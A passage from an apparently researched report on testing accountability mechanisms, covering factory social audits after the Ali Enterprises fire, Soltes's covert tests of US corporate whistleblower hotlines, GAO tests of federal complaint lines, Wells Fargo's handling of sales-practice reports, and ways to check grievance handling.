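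The two sides agreed to mediation. The complainants signed the resulting settlement in March 2020, but RINA refused to. According to a campaigners' account carried by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, RINA indicated that the payments to families were the biggest obstacle. The settlement would also have required RINA to be more open about its policies on corruption and conflicts of interest.

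Italy's National Contact Point (2020) closed the case that December. It recommended that RINA make a "humanitarian gesture without any implication in terms of liability", do more to identify risks in sectors like Pakistan's textile industry, and help improve the certification system. These recommendations don't establish that RINA's audit was deficient. A trade union confederation on the office's advisory committee asked it to publish the mediator's report, but RINA did not agree. In its reply to campaigners, RINA (2021) promised scholarships for children in Pakistan but rejected any liability and declined to apologise.

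In a separate criminal case, a Karachi court convicted two men in September 2020 of starting the fire deliberately. The arson does not explain why people couldn't get out.

The proceedings in Italy leave open how the factory passed its audit. Managers may have unlocked the exits for the visit and relocked them afterwards, or the auditors may have seen locked exits and failed to report them, and each problem calls for a different remedy. According to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Complaint filed against Italian auditor for ignoring fatal flaws in garment factory*, the complainants had asked RINA to publish its audit report and remove contractual barriers to openness between auditors and clients. Publication would at least let outsiders compare what the auditors recorded with what investigators found after the fire.

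### Remedies for each cause

The best-tested remedy for letting companies choose and pay their own auditors is Gujarat's combination of assigned auditors, central payment and back-checks. A cheaper and more common proposal is to change the auditor every few years. *Monitoring the Monitors* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2014), a summary of the factory study, recommends this rotation because returning auditors recorded fewer violations.

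Rotating auditors is probably not enough on its own. Gujarat already limited auditors to three years in a row with the same client, and they still reported false readings on a large scale. A firm that must leave one client can still use a reputation for leniency to attract others. This could also weaken SLCP's 2025 rule against using the same verification firm two years running, because the factory still chooses the next firm. The RBA addresses this more directly by choosing the firm itself. But its quality checks rely on evidence from the factory, whereas the engineering colleges in Gujarat took their own samples.

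One drawback of rotation is that it may slow audits down. Managers at audit firms told Short and colleagues that auditors who know a site can finish sooner. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assigning an auditor for more than one year may be better when a client's accounts are complicated. A fixed term of, say, three years would give the auditor time to learn the business without an incentive to please the client, as long as the client couldn't shorten or extend the term.

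Even an honest auditor may believe forged records. Training auditors to spot a manipulated payroll should help, and the factory data are consistent with that, though the effect of each course was small. A back-check helps only if the second auditor uses different evidence from the first. In a pollution audit, that can be a fresh sample from the chimney. For working hours, the closest equivalent may be interviews with workers away from the factory, or production data that a customer already holds.

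Judd and Kuruvilla want companies to get more of their information from workers and unions. They cite a separate Cornell analysis in which compliance was significantly higher where workers could bargain with managers over conditions. The analysis is evidence that bargaining improves working conditions, but it did not test whether audits become more accurate.

Workers give auditors better information only if they feel free to speak. In *The Politics of Code Enforcement and Implementation*, Kim (2013) studied how Vietnamese clothing and footwear factories put codes into practice and found conflict and attempts at evasion. Choosing interviewers whom workers are more likely to trust may help counter coaching. Social auditors told Short and colleagues that factories tend to have mainly female workers, who talk more openly to women. This would explain why teams with women recorded more violations,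 but women may also have searched more thoroughly or applied the rules more strictly.

In the factory data, unannounced visits recorded only slightly more violations than announced ones, and the difference could be chance, so there is little support for the expectation that surprise visits also make coaching harder. But a count of all violations could easily hide a large effect on the few things managers can change overnight, such as whether the fire exits are locked.

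A narrow scope causes auditors to miss problems even if they are honest, skilled and free to report. ISEAL's *'Good intentions are not enough'* describes an analysis by BSR, a business network, of Sedex audit reports. Over three years, auditors recorded 235,000 breaches, of which only 935 (0.4 percent) were specific to gender. The share is more likely low because auditors were poor at finding such breaches than because the breaches were rare. A worker is unlikely to report harassment in a ten-minute interview about pay and hours, and harassers don't keep records that an auditor could check.

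Adding the missing subjects to the criteria and training auditors to investigate them could help audits catch more violations. The rejected RINA settlement, for example, would have promoted audits that also examine customers' buying practices, because late changes to an order can cause overtime that the auditor then blames on the factory. None of these studies tested a wider scope, and it may make results less consistent. Short and colleagues left findings on the right to organise out of their count partly because auditors' interpretations of some categories varied by country.

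Neither the Gujarat experiment nor the factory study isolated the effect of visit length. Larger teams recorded more violations, but the audit company sent them to larger factories, which have more to find. The prices in Gujarat are better evidence that time matters, because an auditor whose fee doesn't cover the work has to skip some of it or lose money. Someone other than the client should therefore set both the fee and the number of days, as the RBA does for the days. An extra day won't reveal that an exit is usually locked if managers keep it open until the auditors leave, so a brief, unannounced second visit would be more useful for finding such violations.

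### Whether to repair audits or replace them

Some critics think these repairs don't address the main problem. In *Checking Boxes Cheating Workers* (2025), the advocacy group Partners for Dignity and Rights argues that social auditing is inadequate for protecting workers. The group is particularly worried about the EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, which requires large companies to look for abuses in their supply chains. If companies can satisfy such laws by buying audits, demand will grow whether or not the audits are accurate. The group cites industry estimates that social auditing is already worth over $300 million and growing rapidly.

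The group's cases include the Hulu garment factory in Cambodia and two factories in Thailand, Hong Seng Knitting and V.K. Garment. According to a summary by Human Trafficking Search, most of the workers were women, and those in Thailand were migrants whose immigration status made them vulnerable. Several well-known audit firms and the Fair Labor Association, a body that monitors factories for its members, had audited or investigated these sites. The cases support the argument that standard methods work badly for workers who risk the most by speaking up. They can't show how often audits fail, because the group chose them as examples of failure.

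Audit firms respond to criticism partly by pointing to the limits of their role. In an earlier statement on Ali Enterprises, RINA said that first the company and then the local authorities are responsible for enforcing workplace safety rules, and that its own work did not contribute to the fire. The first point is fair, since a certifier can't fine a factory or order it to unlock a door. But customers rely on a certificate to know whether the factory meets the standard, and the certifier is responsible for that judgement.

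RINA's other defence, that it followed the accreditation rules, is harder to assess without the full audit file. If it is correct, the blame falls on the rules rather than on RINA, and other certificates issued under the same rules may also be unreliable.

The better argument for keeping audits comes from Gujarat, where many of the same audit firms that had reported false readings became much more accurate when their incentives changed. Critics can reply that Gujarat had a regulator that could cut off a plant's electricity, and a research team to fund and run the reform. A clothing brand can stop buying from a factory, but it may not want to if the factory is cheap and delivers on time. Judd and Kuruvilla therefore think a mandatory system may be needed, with a larger role for workers and unions.

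These positions are partly compatible, since a law could require companies to check their suppliers and forbid the suppliers from choosing the auditor. In the meantime, SLCP's rotation rule makes it possible to compare firms, because many factories will have results from one firm and then another. If recorded violations rise when the firm changes, the earlier firm may have been lenient. Back-checks on a random sample of those factories would show which firm was right.

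## Testing whether a published hotline can be reached

A hotline is easier to test than a factory's working hours, because an assessor can find it in the code of conduct and try to use it as an employee would. The people handling a report might take more care if they knew it came from an assessor, so the assessor doesn't tell them. This is a *covert test*.

Soltes ran covert tests on a sample of large US companies in 2017 and circulated the results as a working paper the next year. The journal version, *Paper Versus Practice* (Soltes 2020), keeps the main figures but describes some of them more cautiously. For example, it says that "some" of the obstacles he met made a reporting channel unusable, where the working paper said "many". The working paper's abstract also argued that complaints about companies routinely ignoring allegations are overstated. The journal abstract replaces that argument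 with the finding that about 10 percent of companies did not respond in time. The detailed counts below come from the working paper.

### Finding and trying the hotlines

Soltes started with 3,643 listed companies incorporated in the United States, excluding real estate investment trusts. He kept only the 685 in the S&P 500 or the S&P 400, stock indices of large and medium-sized companies, because smaller companies are less likely to offer a web or e-mail channel and more likely to find it odd to receive several inquiries in two months. He drew 250 of the 685 at random. Their average market value was about $32 billion, compared with less than $7 billion for listed companies as a whole.

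He looked for each hotline in the company's most recent code of conduct. If the code gave no contact details, he searched the websites of NAVEX and Convercent, the two contractors that run most US hotlines. If that failed, he phoned the company and asked. Many employees would give up sooner, so a company could do well in his tests even if its hotline was hard to find.

He then tried every phone line and web page he had found. On the phone, he said he wanted to make an anonymous report, waited for confirmation that he could, and said he would call back later. On the web, he followed the company's link to see whether it led to a usable form. He could test an e-mail address only by writing to it, so he tested only the ones he planned to send an inquiry to.

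The tests turned up 53 obstacles of twelve types:

| Channel | Obstacle | Number |
|---|---|---:|
| Web | The link leads to a contractor's general site, and the contractor sends callers back to the company | 20 |
| Web | The form requires details such as a location, but the company's own are not among the options | 13 |
| Web | The page does not load | 6 |
| Web | The page loads only some of the time | 2 |
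| Web | The link leads to the company's home page | 1 |
| Web | The code gives conflicting links, and not all of them work | 1 |
| E-mail | The message bounces back | 4 |
| E-mail | The address accepts messages only from company accounts | 1 |
| Phone | The line is disconnected | 2 |
| Phone | The number does not reach the hotline | 1 |
| Phone | The person who answers does not know that they are responsible for taking reports | 1 |
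| Phone | Nobody is available for part of the advertised hours | 1 |

Some of these faults also undermined anonymity. The employee who did not know about her role first told Soltes he had the wrong number, but later used caller ID to call him back and offered to take an "anonymous" report. The address that accepted only company accounts would have given the employer the name of everyone who used it.

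### How far to trust the 20 percent

Forty-nine of the 250 companies in the sample (19.6 percent) had at least one obstacle. Another 19 could not be tested, for example because their contact details were behind a staff login. Without those 19, the share is 49 of 231, or 21.2 percent.

Sampling error could move either figure by about five percentage points, giving a range of roughly 15 to 25 percent if the base is 250 companies and 16 to 27 percent if it is 231. Both ranges are slightly too wide for the 685 companies he drew from, because he sampled more than a third of them. If all 19 untested companies had an obstacle, the share in the sample would be 27 percent.

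Soltes considers his figure conservative, with good reason. Large companies usually have a compliance department to maintain the hotline, while at smaller ones the company lawyer may do it part-time. An outsider also can't see faults that occur after a report arrives. One company replied to his inquiry three weeks after he sent it, explaining that "something happened with the mailbox". Under his tests, that channel would have counted as free of obstacles.

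The figure could also be too high for employees, because some companies may have given their staff newer contact details than those in the public code. That would not explain a hotline answered by someone who doesn't know it is a hotline. Suppliers and former employees also have only the public version.

More importantly, an obstacle on one channel does not make a company unreachable. An employee who finds a dead link may still be able to phone. Soltes separately identified faults serious enough to break a channel, such as a disconnected line or a page that doesn't load. By the counts in the table, there were 16 of these, so at most 7 percent of the tested companies had one. He did not include the general contractor links or the unusable location menus, though either could stop someone who was already nervous from reporting. The claim in ProMarket, a University of Chicago blog, that company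 hotlines "in many cases" do not work is stronger than these numbers support.

Although 214 companies had a phone hotline, only five obstacles occurred on the phone, compared with 43 on the web. This is a reason to publish both a phone number and a web link, and to print them next to each other.

NAVEX and Convercent ran about 82 percent of the phone lines and 91 percent of the web forms. Only one company had built its own form. Outsourcing gives a small compliance team a phone line that someone answers at night, but the company and the contractor can each easily assume that the other is checking the link.

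### Companies that discourage anonymous reports

A company with a working hotline may still deter people from using it. The codes of conduct at 33 of the 250 companies (13 percent) explicitly discouraged anonymous reports, for instance by telling staff that they may stay anonymous but "are encouraged to identify" themselves. Soltes did not count this as an obstacle.

A company can have a fair reason for such wording, since investigators can do more with a report if they know whom to ask for details. But many hotline users don't want to give their names. According to NAVEX figures he cites, 58 percent of reports to its clients in 2016 were anonymous.

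The wording was more common at companies whose characteristics predicted weak financial controls and at those with more past violations. In his model, going from one recent violation to three raised the chance of such wording from 10 to 17 percent. He suggests that these companies may want to investigate faster or may not want to hear about problems at all, and the figures are compatible with both explanations.

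### Four inquiries and the answers

Soltes wrote four inquiries to find out whether anyone would reply. He based them on trade magazines and news reports, and asked experienced compliance officers from companies outside the sample to comment on them. The officers thought his first drafts were too precise and well organised to pass for real reports, so he made them more casual.

- **Bribery:** a city council member wants to use the company's parking lot for an event at his child's school, and the council makes zoning decisions that affect the company. Is it all right to agree?
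- **Accounts:** a supervisor wants to delay paying invoices so that this quarter's budget balances. Should the employee go along with it?
- **Harassment:** a photo shows a colleague at a white-supremacist rally holding a sign with a swastika. Does this break company policy?
- **Discrimination:** a supervisor gives client accounts to staff who drink with the client, and the writer doesn't drink for religious reasons. What should the writer do?

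He mixed the subjects because several accounting questions in a row would have looked suspicious. Fewer than 2 percent of hotline reports concern accounting or auditing, according to NAVEX.

Soltes had planned to submit some inquiries by phone but gave up after a pilot, because the people taking the calls wrote down such different versions that companies would not have received the same question. At one company, the line went dead after 11 minutes and, on a second try, after 13. The second call dropped while the call-taker was looking for the PIN that lets an anonymous caller check for a reply. Soltes couldn't tell whether this was a coincidence.

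He therefore filed every inquiry through a web form or, where there was none, by e-mail. He spread them over two months in random order, so that no company received several at once. About two weeks after filing each inquiry, he checked for a reply. He ignored automatic messages, and he treated an inquiry as closed if the company had shut the case without replying or had not answered within 14 days.

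| Inquiry | Sent | Closed without a timely answer | Average days to first reply | Average length of reply in words |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Bribery | 152 | 15 (9.9%) | 5.1 | 116 |
| Accounts | 161 | 12 (7.5%) | 4.1 | 175 |
| Harassment | 164 | 19 (11.6%) | 4.2 | 135 |
| Discrimination | 161 | 18 (11.2%) | 5.3 | 145 |
| All | 638 | 64 (10.0%) | 4.7 | 143 |

The differences in the share of closed inquiries could be due to chance. Both versions of the study describe the inquiries as going to nearly 250 companies, but each inquiry reached only about 160 because many companies had no web or e-mail channel that the researcher could use. The working paper gives the response rate as more than 90 percent of companies, but the table counts inquiries, almost exactly 90 percent of which received a timely answer.

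This result is good news for people whose reports get through, and it weakens the claim that companies set up hotlines only as legal cover. It may understate how many companies acted, because some may have investigated and closed the case without writing back. The journal version adds a less encouraging figure from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator. Among people who took allegations to its whistleblower programme, 83 percent had already raised them inside the company. Both figures can be right, because people satisfied with the company's answer have little reason to contact the SEC.

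A prompt answer can also be a poor one, and measuring speed alone would have missed how much the companies' answers conflicted. Most companies asked for more information about the parking lot, but 46 gave a definite answer straight away. About half of those said yes, including one that said lending the lot would make it a "good steward to the community". The rest said no, including one that said its anti-bribery and lobbying policies specifically prohibited it. On the invoices, some companies warned of financial fraud, others saw ordinary cash management, and two sent the writer to the local human resources manager.

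### Government tests of two public lines

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has used covert calls to test public services. One was the Labor Department's Wage and Hour Division, which takes workers' complaints about unpaid wages. Kutz and Meyer (2009) described the results to a House committee in *Department Of Labor*.

GAO's investigators posed as workers and phoned the division's offices in five states with ten invented cases based on real ones. When the division followed up, other investigators played the employers, so GAO could see how staff treated both workers and employers. Soltes saw only the reply.

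Of 115 calls to field offices, 87 (76 percent) went straight to voicemail. An investigator posing as a convenience store clerk in Miami left seven messages that nobody returned. Twice during business hours, that office's recorded message said it was closed. Staff successfully investigated only one of the ten complaints. They never investigated three, and five never entered the division's database. One of those five was a message alleging that children were operating heavy machinery at a meat-packing plant during school hours, even though the division said child labour was its top priority.

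Ten cases are too few for a reliable failure rate, and GAO did not choose the offices at random. Even in a random sample, five failures out of ten would be consistent with a true rate anywhere between about 19 and 81 percent. But the tests did reveal that staff never entered some complaints in the division's database, which a review of the database alone would have missed. Kutz and Meyer also reviewed a random sample of recorded cases and found that the division often handled complaints adequately once staff had entered them and assigned an investigator.

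The second hotline GAO tested was the Veterans Crisis Line, a phone, chat and text service for veterans at risk of suicide. GAO's *Veterans Crisis Line* (2016) describes this test, which was much more rigorous and covered a single line. The Department of Veterans Affairs aimed to answer 90 percent of calls at the line's main centre within 30 seconds.

The testers divided July and August 2015 into 496 three-hour blocks. They sampled blocks from the night, morning, afternoon and evening, then picked four ten-minute slots at random within each chosen block. They completed 119 of the 144 planned calls, using 20 phone numbers with randomly chosen area codes so that caller ID would not identify them. Two analysts separately timed each recording.

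GAO estimated that staff answered 73 percent of calls within 30 seconds, with a margin of error of nine percentage points. Even the top of that range, 82 percent, is below the target. An estimated 99 percent of callers got through within two minutes. The result matched the department's own figures, and GAO found its test calls in the line's records with the correct times. After a check like this, an assessor can trust an organisation's call records more and needs fewer test calls next time.

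The text service did worse. GAO sent 14 messages with a simple greeting and got no response to four. The sample was small, and staff prioritize messages that mention a crisis. The department had heard of no problems, but it relied on its contractor to monitor the service, and the contractor told GAO that nobody tested it routinely. The lack of reports was therefore weak evidence that the service had no problems.

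The veterans' crisis line shared a phone number with a general suicide prevention line, and callers had to press 1 to reach it. GAO made 34 further calls without pressing anything, as a distressed or confused caller might. Most were answered within 30 seconds, but three callers waited 8, 9 and 18 minutes. The line worked for people who followed the instructions exactly, but an assessor should also test likely mistakes, because these sometimes led to long waits.

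Later reviews examined both services. Military Times (2017) reported an inspector general's finding that more than a quarter of crisis line calls still went to backup centres, whose staff might have less training in veterans' issues. According to Task & Purpose, a more recent GAO review found that responders answered 98 percent of over 243,500 texts between fiscal years 2021 and 2024. That is a large improvement on 10 out of 14 if the two are comparable, but such a count comes from operating records, which might not include texts lost on the way.

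GAO's *Fair Labor Standards Act* reports that the Labor Department declined to pursue about 20 percent of complaints between 2014 and 2019. The share varied widely by region, and the department did not systematically track its reasons for declining. These findings cover only complaints that reached the department, so they don't show whether callers now find it easier to get through.

### The ethics of covert tests

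Covert tests deceive people and take up their time. The ethics board at Soltes's university ruled that his project was not research on human subjects, because he was writing to companies and not to people. The university's lawyers then worried that it might involve fraudulent misrepresentation, which means knowingly making a false statement that harms someone who relies on it.

He changed the design to reduce that risk. The inquiries mostly asked for advice about something that might happen, used words such as "suppose", and named nobody. This made it harder for a company to start a costly investigation. He answered no follow-up questions, though many companies asked for details. If a form required him to say whether he was an employee, he kept the default option and added that he did not want to reveal his actual position. He also agreed never to name the companies.

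These precautions reduced the deception but did not remove it. One inquiry refers to "my supervisor", who did not exist, and the whole test depended on companies assuming that a real employee was writing. The ethics board's reasoning is also open to question, because people at those companies read the inquiries, worried about them and wrote back. After receiving the question about invoices, one company consulted its chief financial officer, and another said it had hired an outside forensics expert. Managers there might also have wondered which of their staff had sent the inquiry.

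The case for covert tests is that an undetected fault can do much more harm. An employee who can't get through may give up, and the misconduct continues. A caller who can't reach the crisis line could die. GAO's 119 calls also added little to the load of a service that was receiving more than half a million a year. They made up about one in every 750 calls during the two months. When a responder on the shared number asked one tester whether they were safe and could hold, the tester ended the call.

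An assessor can limit deception and disruption by using the least intrusive test that provides the information needed. Checking whether a link works deceives nobody. Calling the hotline and ending the call once someone offers to take a report involves a small untruth and takes a few minutes of that person's time. An invented concern is needed only to test how the company responds to a report, and it should not implicate a real person or suggest an emergency.

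An assessor can also submit a *seeded report*, a test report that the company has agreed to in advance but the handlers don't know about. Consent largely removes the legal problem and lets the assessor answer follow-up questions. Someone at the company can also stop the test before it becomes expensive. But companies with poor hotlines may refuse, and the manager who agrees to the test may warn the people who run the hotline. Covert tests therefore give a fairer picture of an industry, while seeded reports suit a company that wants to find its own faults.

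### What the public loses when companies are not named

Soltes kept the names confidential, so employees can't look up whether their company was among the 49, and investors can't ask the board about it. Other researchers can't retest the same companies to see whether they have fixed the faults. Companies that maintained their hotlines also get no credit.

GAO named the agencies it tested and published audio clips of some calls to the Labor Department. It could also ask agencies for changes, and the Department of Veterans Affairs agreed to test its text service daily and gave July 2016 as the date. An academic has no such authority over a company, so publicity would have been one of the few ways to pressure it.

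His university had reason to be careful, because a company could claim that a quoted answer had damaged its reputation. That risk seems much smaller for a dead link or a disconnected number, which any reader can check. An assessor could privately tell each company about such faults, allow perhaps 30 days to fix them, and then publish the results with company names, while keeping the answers to the inquiries anonymous. Companies might still object, but the public would get the most useful part of the findings.

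Prosecutors considering leniency for a company's compliance programme usually rely on evidence that the company supplies after it is in trouble. Soltes proposes giving them results from an earlier test, in which the FBI calls the hotline before any charges, when the company has had no chance to fix it.

### A procedure in five steps

The tests above suggest a procedure that would work for any organisation, including an AI developer. Its first three steps test reachability and the last two test responsiveness.

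1. **Locate the channel.** Start from the published code and follow only its instructions. Save a dated copy of the page, and note who may use the channel and whether the code discourages anonymity. If the contact details are behind a staff login, record that outsiders cannot find them.
2. **Connect.** Call the number and open the link from outside the company's network. Try at different hours, including at night if the company advertises a 24-hour service. A recorded message or a contractor's general home page does not count as a connection.
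3. **Submit a report.** Complete the form or call without giving a name, and check that every required field has an option that fits. For a phone report, ask the call-taker to read it back. If the test has to avoid an invented concern, stop just before sending and record that this step is incomplete.
4. **Receive an acknowledgement.** Look for a case number or a message confirming that the report arrived, and record how long it took. An automatic receipt is enough here, although it does not show that anyone has read the report.
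5. **Receive an answer.** Check whether a person replies to the actual question within a set time, and keep the text so that someone can judge its quality. Investigation and protection from retaliation need separate tests.

The time limits should suit the purpose. Soltes chose two weeks because an employee who has to decide about a suspicious payment can't wait much longer. The EU's Whistleblower Directive allows much more time, so a company could fail his test and still comply.

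Assessors should report the results for each channel and step separately, so that readers can distinguish a company with one faulty web form from a company that nobody can reach. Assessors should also state how many companies they tested at each step, because companies with broken channels drop out before anyone can measure their answers. For his study, Soltes sampled 250 companies. Of these, 231 had a channel he could test, and he sent each inquiry to about 160.

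A single test call will catch a disconnected number but can easily miss an intermittent fault. If a line fails on one call in five, a single call has an 80 percent chance of getting through. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure, a tester would need to make 14 calls, spread out so that they don't all fall in the same good or bad period. That is probably too many for a survey of hundreds of companies, but it is only about an hour's work for a single company.

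A company can run the first two steps itself every week to catch faults it might otherwise miss. In 2016, NAVEX's clients received a median of 1.4 reports for every 100 employees. At that rate, a company with 500 staff would receive about seven reports a year, so its hotline could be out of service for a month before the lack of reports seemed unusual.

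## Testing whether complaints are resolved and complainants protected

A prompt reply from a hotline shows that someone reads the reports. Soltes got timely answers to about 90 percent of his inquiries, but he couldn't tell whether any company would have investigated a real allegation, corrected the problem or protected the person who raised it. To find that out, an assessor needs access to case files, staff and past complainants.

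### What Wells Fargo did with its reports

Staff in Wells Fargo's retail business opened accounts that customers had not authorised, largely because of pressure to meet sales goals. The *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017) by the bank's independent directors gives a fuller account than Soltes of how the bank handled reports of this. The directors found that the bank investigated such allegations and that its investigators don't appear to have felt pressure to drop cases. About 1,000 people a year lost their jobs or resigned over sales violations, with 1,142 doing so in 2012.

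The bank was much slower to act on the pattern behind the cases. In August 2004, a manager in the investigations unit wrote that staff felt they could not meet their sales goals without cheating and feared losing their jobs if they missed them. The manager recommended that the bank consider reducing or eliminating the goals. The chief auditor and several others received the analysis, but the directors found no evidence that it went any higher. In September 2016, the bank announced that it would end the goals.

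Senior auditors received another warning in July 2012, when the head of corporate security e-mailed them about "a concerning trend" that included more reports to the hotline. They did not follow up, and one said he had assumed the sender was doing so. In December 2013, the auditors rated the unit that handled sales allegations "Effective" without reviewing individual allegations or interviewing bankers. They were satisfied because the bank identified violations, investigated them and fired the people responsible.

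An assessor who traced 50 of these reports might therefore have found 50 properly closed cases. To see the problem, the assessor would have had to read the cases together and ask why so many people in one business were breaking the same rule. One senior executive at the time thought that 1,000 dismissals a year was no disaster in such a large business, especially as some of the violations were minor. So an assessor should also ask what managers changed because of the previous year's reports, apart from dismissing people.

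### Turning the UN criteria into observations

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, set out what is expected of governments and companies. Principle 31 lists eight criteria for an effective grievance mechanism outside the courts. The UN Human Rights Council's *Piloting Principles for Effective Company Stakeholders Grievance Mechanisms* (2011) describes the five pilot projects that led to these criteria.

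The criteria are qualities such as legitimacy, so an assessor has to decide what counts as evidence of each. The last column of the table lists one possible kind of evidence per criterion.

| Criterion | Meaning | What an assessor could observe |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | The intended users trust the mechanism, and someone is accountable for fair handling | Whether investigators can question a senior manager without that manager's approval |
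| Accessible | The intended users know about it and get help with any barriers | Whether the people who use it resemble the workforce in sex, language and type of contract |
| Predictable | It has a known procedure with an indicative time for each stage | The share of cases that met the published time at each stage |
| Equitable | Complainants can get the information and advice they need to take part fairly | Whether complainants could bring an adviser and answer the company's evidence before the decision |
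| Transparent | The parties hear about progress, and the public can learn how well it performs | Dated updates in the case files, and published totals that match those files |
| Rights-compatible | Outcomes respect internationally recognised human rights | Whether the remedy made good the harm, and whether workers had to give up legal rights to get it |
| A source of continuous learning | The operator uses past cases to prevent new ones | A rule, target or budget that managers changed because of complaints |
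| Based on engagement and dialogue | The operator consults users about the mechanism and resolves complaints through dialogue | Minutes showing what workers' representatives proposed and what the company did about it |

Wells Fargo's handling of its reports would have failed on continuous learning, even if every case had met its deadline.

One of the easier checks is to compare the people who use a reporting channel with the workforce it serves. Amader Kotha, a helpline for garment workers in Bangladesh, received almost 520,000 calls between July 2014 and January 2026. According to FashionUnited's *How useful are grievance mechanisms for garment workers?*, close to 60 percent of callers are men, although women make up 53 to 60 percent of garment workers. Women's share of callers has risen from about 14 percent at the start to as much as 45 percent. An assessor would want to know why women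 still call less. They may have less access to a phone, less trust in the helpline or different problems.

Most of the criteria concern process, and only rights-compatibility deals directly with what the complainant receives. A company could answer on time, consult its workers and publish its totals, yet give complainants very little. An assessor should therefore record the remedy in each case as well as the steps that led to it.

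A desk-based benchmark scores only what companies publish, so it provides little information on most of these observations. It is cheap, can cover hundreds of companies, and will identify those that publish no complaints procedure. But a company that promises to investigate within 30 days would get the same credit whether it usually takes 20 days or 200, and a company that handles complaints well but publishes little would score badly. Benchmarks are therefore more useful for choosing which companies to examine than for deciding whether their mechanisms work.

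### Tracing a report from intake to closure

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) lists questions for prosecutors to use in judging a company's compliance programme. One is whether the company periodically tests its hotline, for example by following a report from start to finish. Prosecutors consider the programme both as it stood at the time of the offence and as it stands when they decide on charges, so a company with dated records of earlier tests is in a better position than one that starts testing after investigators arrive.

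An assessor who picks cases from the company's database will miss any report that staff never entered, as happened to half of GAO's test complaints to the Labor Department. If the company outsources its hotline, the assessor can start from the contractor's log instead. If the log has 120 reports and the company's database has 112, the assessor looks for the missing eight. Some may be duplicates that the company merged, but others may have been lost.

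Suppose one of the 120 came from a warehouse worker who said a supervisor was signing off safety checks that nobody had done. The assessor first compares the date in the contractor's log with the date the company opened a case, then checks who could read the file. If the supervisor's own manager received it, the company may have exposed the worker before the investigation began. The assessor then looks at what the investigator did. Asking the supervisor for an explanation produces weak evidence, while comparing the signed checks with shift rosters and door records could show whether anyone was there to do them.

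If the investigator upheld the complaint, the assessor looks for proof that the company carried out the remedy, such as new inspection records that someone other than the supervisor has verified. Finally, the assessor checks what the company told the worker and whether it met any legal deadlines, such as the EU's.

Tracing complaints requires the company's cooperation and risks revealing to the assessor who complained. Removing names from the files may not be enough at a site with six employees, where a complaint's subject matter can reveal who made it.

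### Re-examining closed cases

Tracing shows whether the company followed its procedure, but its conclusion could still be wrong. To test the conclusions, a second investigator can decide a sample of closed cases without seeing the original decisions. Like any back-check, this needs fresh evidence, such as testimony from a witness the first investigator did not interview.

The assessor can estimate how often the company closes cases wrongly by reviewing a random sample of closed cases. The sample sizes needed are the same as for false time records. Competent people can disagree about a borderline case, so the assessor should separate differences of judgement from clear mistakes such as ignored evidence.

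It is worth adding extra cases from the categories most likely to conceal a failure, such as complaints that the company closed for lack of detail. Welch and Stubben (2020), in *Throw Out Your Assumptions About Whistleblowing*, a magazine article on their hotline research, argue that such reports are particularly useful for avoiding lawsuits and fines. Compliance officers told them that some employees write very little at first because they want to see who will respond before they disclose more. If nobody replies with a question, the company loses the information.

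Welch and Stubben make a similar case for second-hand reports, which investigators often discount. First-hand reports tend to be about an employee's own minor problems, such as a broken thermostat, while second-hand reports more often concern serious wrongdoing by someone else. An assessor should therefore check whether investigators looked for witnesses and documents before dismissing a report as hearsay.

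Contacting past complainants can reveal whether a remedy lasted. A file may show that a company reinstated a worker in March, but only the worker or a later payroll record can show whether he or she was still employed in September.

### Why a low number of reports is ambiguous

The number of reports depends on how many people see something wrong and on what share of them report it. Two factories with 1,000 workers each could both receive ten reports in a year, even if 20 workers saw a serious breach at the first and 200 did at the second. If each report came from a different witness, half of the witnesses reported it at the first factory and only 5 percent did at the second.

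A survey can help separate the two factors. The assessor asks workers whether they saw a breach in the past year, whether they reported it and, if not, why. Asking them to name the reporting channel without a prompt tests whether they know of it, since people may claim to recognise a channel that the questionnaire names. Workers should answer away from their managers, and an outsider should hold the replies. Workers who distrust the hotline may distrust the survey too, so even a careful survey will probably understate the number of unreported breaches.

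General questions about employee satisfaction are a poor way to test whether complaints are resolved and complainants protected. Wells Fargo's former chief executive relied partly on positive employee surveys, and the directors concluded that the favourable overall results had contributed to the bank's failure to understand the problem with its sales practices.

Another approach is to compare reports with a measure that doesn't depend on anyone speaking up. At Wells Fargo, the directors' consultants used the share of new accounts in which customers had deposited more than a trivial sum. That share fell from about 90 percent in 2005 to below 80 percent in 2012, which suggests that staff were opening more accounts that customers did not want. Allegations of sales violations rose over much of the same period and peaked in late 2013, so in this case more reports did accompany more misconduct.

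Allegations then fell, and the share of funded accounts recovered to over 95 percent by 2016. In April 2015, the head of the Community Bank told directors that hotline allegations about sales quality had dropped by 10 percent in 2014. The directors on the risk committee considered her presentation too superficial and optimistic. The funding data suggest that at least some of the improvement was real, but the sales goals were still in place.

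### Report volume and later lawsuits

Research across many companies found the opposite of what happened at Wells Fargo, where reports rose for years. *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) summarises a working-paper version of a study by Stubben and Welch, which covered more than 900 listed US companies. They measured how actively each company used its reporting system, partly by the number of reports from employees, and compared this with later lawsuits. The table shows the differences associated with an increase of one standard deviation in use, roughly the gap between an average company and a fairly active one.

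| | Following year | Following three years |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pending lawsuits | 3.9% fewer | 6.9% fewer |
| Total legal settlements | 8.9% lower | 20.4% lower |

For a company that would otherwise have 50 pending lawsuits, 3.9 percent is about two lawsuits. Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing* gives slightly different one-year figures, 3.8 and 9.1 percent, apparently from another draft. Welch and Stubben also write in their 2020 article that companies with more internal reports have fewer fines.

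If companies received more reports mainly because they had worse problems, they should also face more lawsuits, but these results show the opposite. Stubben and Welch infer that reports give managers a chance to deal with problems early. They found no evidence that active use of the channels was associated with more reports to regulators.

But the study does not show that encouraging reports causes lawsuits to fall. The more active companies also tended to be more profitable and better governed, and good managers could promote a hotline and avoid lawsuits for other reasons. The researchers received no names or text from the reports, which makes it harder to judge how serious the allegations were. The associations are also averages across hundreds of companies, so an assessor who sees reports at one company rise from 20 to 30 can't conclude that it has become safer or more dangerous.

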